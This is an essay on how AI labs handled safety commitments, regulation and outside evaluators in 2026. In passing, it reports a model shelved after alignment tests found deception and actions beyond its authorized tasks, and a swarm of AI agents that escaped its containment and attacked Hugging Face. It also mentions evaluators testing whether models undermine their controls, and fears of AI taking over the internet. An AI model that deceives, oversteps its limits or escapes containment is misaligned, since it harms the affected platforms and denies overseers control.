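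Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds did little to persuade governments or other companies of the danger. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Its example was a security standard that the research institute RAND had described as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. In a shorter explanation to *Business Insider*, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

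The complaint about drafting is partly fair. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards above ASL-3, and a rule with impossible requirements would have stopped the company permanently while others continued. Anthropic also deserves some credit for refusing to define the higher levels so loosely that it could always meet them. But fixing a badly drafted rule calls for better thresholds and doesn't require making the duty to pause depend on what rivals do. The only reason Anthropic gives for that change is that others would continue if it paused.

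Anthropic did not claim that the danger had turned out to be smaller, as biologists did when NIH relaxed its guidelines. Two weeks before rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic reported that it had become harder to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It wrote that it was changing the policy before it reached the policy's higher levels, so the change came before compliance could become very burdensome.

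Earlier, smaller changes had also made compliance easier. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company finished a round of tests three days late in 2024 and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month its models first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it dropped the standard's requirement to stop sophisticated insiders. Each change had a practical justification, and Anthropic disclosed them all.

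Critics treated the 2026 rewrite as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now think lab commitments are worthless. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI preferred candor about what one company can do but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such policies never needed to be ironclad to be useful, since governments could turn any widely practiced precaution into a minimum standard. That may be true, but such a policy is a much weaker promise than the one many people thought Anthropic had made in 2023.

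Anthropic has since added some reassurance. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations that its promises do not cover. It has also met some of its new safety goals, which are public but not binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards, which the company finished nearly three months early. This work is useful, and a company can do it without falling behind its rivals.

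### Models held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported problems with deception and with staying within authorized tasks.

OpenAI had already paid to train the model and faced pressure from competitors that did not pause, but it still acted on the new test results. This is better evidence of restraint than Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, because Anthropic still gave selected customers access to Mythos.

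OpenAI probably sacrificed little by shelving GPT-6.1, though. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI went only a few weeks longer than planned without a new model. Businesses also have little use for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could have faced lawsuits over the damage. The decision shows that a lab can hold back a finished model even after dropping its most ambitious promises, but safety and self-interest both favored doing so, and the public facts don't show which mattered more.

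Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now argued that the industry had to slow down, though he still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved.

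Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an accident. The delay is surprising given the reasoning of the February policy. In June, five months before it slowed down alone, Anthropic had warned that doing so could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, despite the six-week delay. Rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. Still, investors did not seem to punish the company for the delay the way many accounts of competitive pressure would predict.

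Reputation may have played a part too. Nolan writes that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and that a coalition had declared a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Amodei proposes that labs across the industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try waiting only 14 days.

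Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice. The November delay looks like a real choice, which also means that Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

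### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to change its military contract was more expensive, and the company knew about the threat in advance. It had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what happened next, drawing on the later court opinion:

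- In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use."
- On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.
- On February 26 Anthropic refused.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and kill targets without a human, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the military uses what it buys.

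The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 2 percent of annual revenue at the $10 billion rate Dubach gives for the period. The designation was a bigger threat because it also kept Claude out of systems contractors ran for the department. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance.

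Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, and the decision probably pleased many of the company's staff. But Anthropic refused before it could know how the public would react, and despite an explicit threat from its own government. Principle best explains the decision, even if the gain in reputation offset some of the losses.

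Hegseth gave his ultimatum on the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect. The timing may be a coincidence, since the policy did not contain the military limits and Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in explaining it. Anthropic's reasoning in the two decisions is still hard to reconcile. It gave up its general promise to pause because others would go ahead without it. Two days later it turned down the Pentagon, although a competitor was likely to step in, and one did. Anthropic probably had more to lose from a pause. Turning down the Pentagon meant losing revenue, but a long pause could leave Anthropic behind the frontier, and the founders believe their whole strategy depends on staying there.

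The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and in August the court found it unconstitutional. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

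On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

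The ruling could discourage other labs from setting similar limits. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A lab can't stop a model from doing something dangerous without that ability, so by this reasoning a company could lose government business for having the means to keep a safety promise.

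## Whether a safety purpose makes AI labs more open to outside rules

In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions on AI than the company did. More often, a legislator or regulator proposes a restriction and a lab decides whether to support it, try to weaken it or oppose it. Founders who have warned the public about AI could plausibly be either more or less willing than other founders to accept such rules.

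A company that has called its own product dangerous can't easily tell a legislature that the danger is imaginary. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Companies that warn about their products also tend to hire people who believed the warnings, and some of them speak out. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging California's governor to approve a safety bill that several of their employers opposed.

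A safety-minded company may also influence its rivals, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible because every lab wants the same few researchers.

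The careful-builder argument can also make a lab less open to outside rules. Founders who created a company because they trusted their own judgment of the danger may see a regulator as another outsider with worse information. They can sincerely favor regulation in general and still object to each rule that would override their judgment. They can also use their expertise to steer a bill toward what they already do, and their reputation for caution makes their amendments look public-spirited.

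Meta and xAI, two rivals without the same founding purpose, offer a rough comparison. Meta began as a social network. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe, but the contrast is less clear because he had earlier helped start OpenAI partly out of fear of AI. DeepMind's position is hard to determine because Google does the lobbying.

### California's two bills

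| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Endorsed before it passed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked that following federal or EU rules be enough | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it became law | Refused |
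| xAI | Musk supported it | No endorsement | Signed the safety chapter only |

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

In a July 2024 letter to the bill's author, Anthropic said it could not support the bill as written. It wanted California to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, and objected to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic asked for. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says that Anthropic publicly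 opposed the bill, which matches the July letter but omits the August one.

Anthropic argued that safety methods were too new for the state to write into law. That was reasonable in 2024, but penalties after the fact are a poor defense against the kind of disaster Anthropic's founders feared most, because a company could not pay for the damage and there might be nobody to sue. On this point Anthropic trusted developers' judgment over the regulator's, as the skeptics would predict.

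OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments. Two of the three safety-founded labs therefore sided with Meta against a bill with real enforcement. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Musk posted that the state should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

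SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue.

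Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature voted, and pointed out that the bill would formalize what several labs already did. Anthropic's main rivals held back from endorsing it, so the endorsement is some evidence that a safety purpose makes a lab more open to outside rules, though the law required Anthropic to give up very little.

OpenAI's position on state law changed after an accident. In July 2026 a swarm of its AI agents escaped an environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then wrote to Newsom asking for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by advocates. California was already investigating the company when it made this request. SB 1047 would have required both measures, but OpenAI's safety purpose had not led it to support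 them in 2024, when it had no public disaster to answer for.

### Brussels and Washington

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

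This pattern fits the idea that founding purpose matters, but Amazon and Microsoft also signed, and neither was founded to make AI safe. Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign, but had to prove its compliance in some other way.

The companies disagreed more sharply about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for relief from state rules on frontier models. That spring Congress considered a bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Amodei called the freeze too blunt in *The New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but SB 53 still took effect in 2026.

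Anthropic has since asked for much more than transparency. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). This comes close to enforcing rules before harm occurs, which Anthropic had objected to in 2024.

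Amodei now said that transparency laws and controls on chip exports "are not enough." He explained that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on these measures because policymakers would accept little else. This explanation is only partly convincing, because California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, after Anthropic had helped to soften it. But the governor vetoed the bill, which suggests that Amodei was right about how hard such a law would be to enact.

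On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Since companies with very different histories all signed the accord, signing it is weak evidence of any founder's purpose. The accord could matter more later, because Washington was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

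### Political spending

Political donations distinguish the companies more clearly. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors a single, light federal framework over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own funds that year to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards on AI.

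Brockman co-founded OpenAI to protect humanity from AI, and he later became a leading donor to a campaign against state AI laws. He gave his own money, so OpenAI can say that the donation doesn't represent the company. He may believe that fifty different sets of rules would make nobody safer. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar reasons for building AI, but by 2026 their money was going to opposite sides of the dispute over state AI laws.

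Anthropic's donation is good evidence that it wants regulation, since much of that regulation would bind Anthropic. The donation also gives the company allies among the people who will write the rules. Lansing charges that Anthropic supports the safety bills it prefers and tries to shape the rest. SB 1047 partly supports this charge, but if Anthropic had only wanted to avoid rules, it could have joined a much larger fund.

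### Letting evaluators in

After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors bank regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

Anthropic began giving independent evaluators access in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff received access and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

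OpenAI named four assessors on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for conflicts of interest, conversations with staff, and the timing of publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company's models and research | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
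| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |
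| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's version falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

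In Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI, the rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding for being unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff will work.

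Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

Anthropic gives evaluators wider access, but it has heavily restricted what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Keeping such information secret might make the world safer, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, so an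 outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on hidden evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research had led some people to call for new regulation. Anthropic let in inspectors whose findings strengthened the case for restricting it, which is better evidence of its openness to outside rules than its support for SB 53.

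This episode gives some support to Amodei's Race to the Top, since OpenAI promised to match Anthropic within days and did admit outsiders. But both companies acted after the Hugging Face attack, when they badly needed to regain trust.

### Why Anthropic wants everyone to slow down

Embedded evaluators are the first step of a three-step plan that Amodei calls "pacing the frontier." The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step.

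Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer of 2026, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

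Even if the danger is that close, Amodei has reasons for not simply slowing Anthropic down. He thinks a company can raise standards elsewhere more effectively when it leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In Gan's model of the AI race, too, much of the benefit of a speed limit disappears when only one lab adopts it.

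An agreement between the companies could also break antitrust law, which can bar competitors from jointly limiting what they produce. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same problem even for sharing safety information, and suggests that a government or private go-between could handle it.

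Anthropic's training delay in November shows that it will pause briefly on its own, but it has not accepted a permanently slower pace while its rivals continue.

A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until everyone agrees, so a lab that expects no agreement can make the same call as a lab that would keep one. Support for a binding law is a better test of whether a lab is open to outside rules, and in November Amodei outlined such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI largely without people) and pace frontier development overall.

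A speed limit on that process would hurt Anthropic, which has told investors it expects to fall behind if it fails to automate its own research. It would also hold back every competitor while Anthropic is at or near the front. Amodei's outline is more convincing than his general appeals because it names the activity he would restrict. Once there is a bill, the amendments Anthropic requests will be even better evidence of how open it is to outside rules.

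Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the September appeal a rare moment of agreement between the major labs but saw other forces still pushing for speed. One of these is politics. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Axios reported that the company does not plan to change its behavior (cited in Political Wire, 2026, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*).

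Prospectuses are full of warnings because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) found that Anthropic's prospectus also covers "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic also warned investors that asking for regulation may hurt the company. This is less common than a warning about regulation itself, and it was a realistic concern after the Pentagon dispute. The Federal Trade Commission's demands for documents in October 2026 are weaker evidence of a backlash, because they went to OpenAI as well.

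### How outsiders score the labs

| Company | SaferAI framework score | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Both sets of scores date from December 2025. The framework scores come from the study by Stelling and colleagues, which the nonprofit SaferAI produced. The 65 criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A definite commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider." Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them.

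Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, which gained from describing in detail how a catastrophe might happen. DeepMind did worst on governance, with 12 percent against Anthropic's 49, because there is little in its framework about who makes decisions and who checks them. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, came third overall with 24 percent, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

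xAI's low score fits its conduct. A draft of its framework contained specific danger thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks in July 2025. The final version, released the next month, had no such thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised.

A good score from SaferAI shows that a company has described a process, but not that the process works. Anthropic's 34 percent was for its May 2025 policy, and the company has since weakened its promise to pause.

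The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, uses a broader method that covers conduct as well as written policy. For its December 2025 index, eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and an optional company survey. The inclusion of conduct helps explain why Google DeepMind ranks well above Meta in the index. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

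The Institute is not neutral. It has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Independent experts set the grades, but the Institute chose the questions, and a company whose founders had similar worries will naturally answer them better.

All three safety-founded labs score higher than Meta and xAI on the index, though two of them are only slightly better than mediocre. A shared founding purpose does not explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are further apart on written commitments than Google DeepMind and xAI are.

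### Other explanations

Having business customers explains some of the pattern about as well as founding purpose does. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI to large companies, which want suppliers that comply with the law, and all three signed the European code. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, refused to sign. Google fits less neatly because it also depends on advertising but runs a large cloud business. Good relations with customers don't always favor safety positions, however. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's attitude toward it could damage its ties with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

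Fear of lawsuits can also make a company want rules. A lab accused of carelessness in court can defend itself by showing that it followed an official standard. Ball proposes letting developers choose to submit to private overseers licensed by the government, in return for legal protection from some claims when customers misuse their models. This motive could apply to any lab, whatever its founders believed, and it grows after an accident. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the same day that OpenAI announced its four assessors.

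Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so a leading firm may gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its challengers relatively more. Lawmakers tried to prevent this by applying recent bills only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to an article in Lawfare, startups doubt that such thresholds spare them. But if size were the main reason labs support regulation, Meta and Google should have been the strongest supporters of SB 53, and the much smaller Anthropic should have resisted it.

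The suspicion is stronger for rules that fall mainly on rivals. Anthropic has long supported controls on exporting advanced chips, which slow its Chinese competitors and place little burden on Anthropic itself. It may be right that those controls make the world safer, but supporting them doesn't show whether it accepts limits on itself. Support for embedded evaluators and a speed limit on automated research is harder to explain as a way to slow rivals.

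A company's technology also affects how it responds to regulation. In 2024 Meta gave away the weights of its main models, the numbers needed to run or modify them. A developer can't shut down copies it no longer controls, and Meta had reason to fear being blamed for what other people did with them. It could have opposed SB 1047 for those reasons alone.

Musk's support for SB 1047 probably reflected his own views more than xAI's, because he had warned about AI for a decade before the bill. He was not consistently open to rules, though. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. When one person controls a company, its position on each law can depend on that person's opinions and quarrels.

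OpenAI's changes of position on regulation are harder to attribute to its founders' purpose. Altman offered in 2015 to support all regulation, and in May 2023 he told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. The company opposed SB 1047 the next year, asked for relief from state laws in 2025, and wanted stronger ones after the accident of 2026. Many of the same people led the company throughout, so the political climate and its immediate problems explain these changes better. Anthropic's position has been steadier. It softened one strong bill, but it was at least as supportive as its main rivals on each of the other measures compared here, and its demands grew as its models became more dangerous. Its founders' purpose probably accounts for part of that difference.

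### Who has a say

These comparisons all concern what companies accept from legislators, officials and expert evaluators, and some critics think this leaves out the public. *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) examines the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute drew up in 2017 at a meeting in the California conference center where biologists had debated recombinant DNA. Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Musk were among the signatories.

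The article argues that people often cite the 1975 conference as a success for self-regulation but overlook how it contained public controversy by leaving the decisions to experts. It argues that the AI principles do the same by restricting public engagement, increasing the industry's control over the rules, and giving top priority to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

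The criticism fits the events of 2026. Chief executives signed the White House accord with the president, and the labs chose their own evaluators. NIH's rules in the 1970s at least required university biosafety committees to include people from the surrounding community, and residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned Biogen in person before it built its laboratory. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given ordinary people a comparable role in its inspections.

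The criticism is weaker against SB 53 and the European AI Act, which elected representatives passed. Experts are also hard to replace when the question is whether a model is hiding its intentions from its developers. But the public has an interest in other questions, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks of AI to its shareholders but not to everyone else, and suggests that the company publish a second risk statement for the public. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and gives this as one reason to slow down. In his plan, developers would use the extra time to make their models safer and outside evaluators would check the results, but none of the three steps gives the public a specific role.
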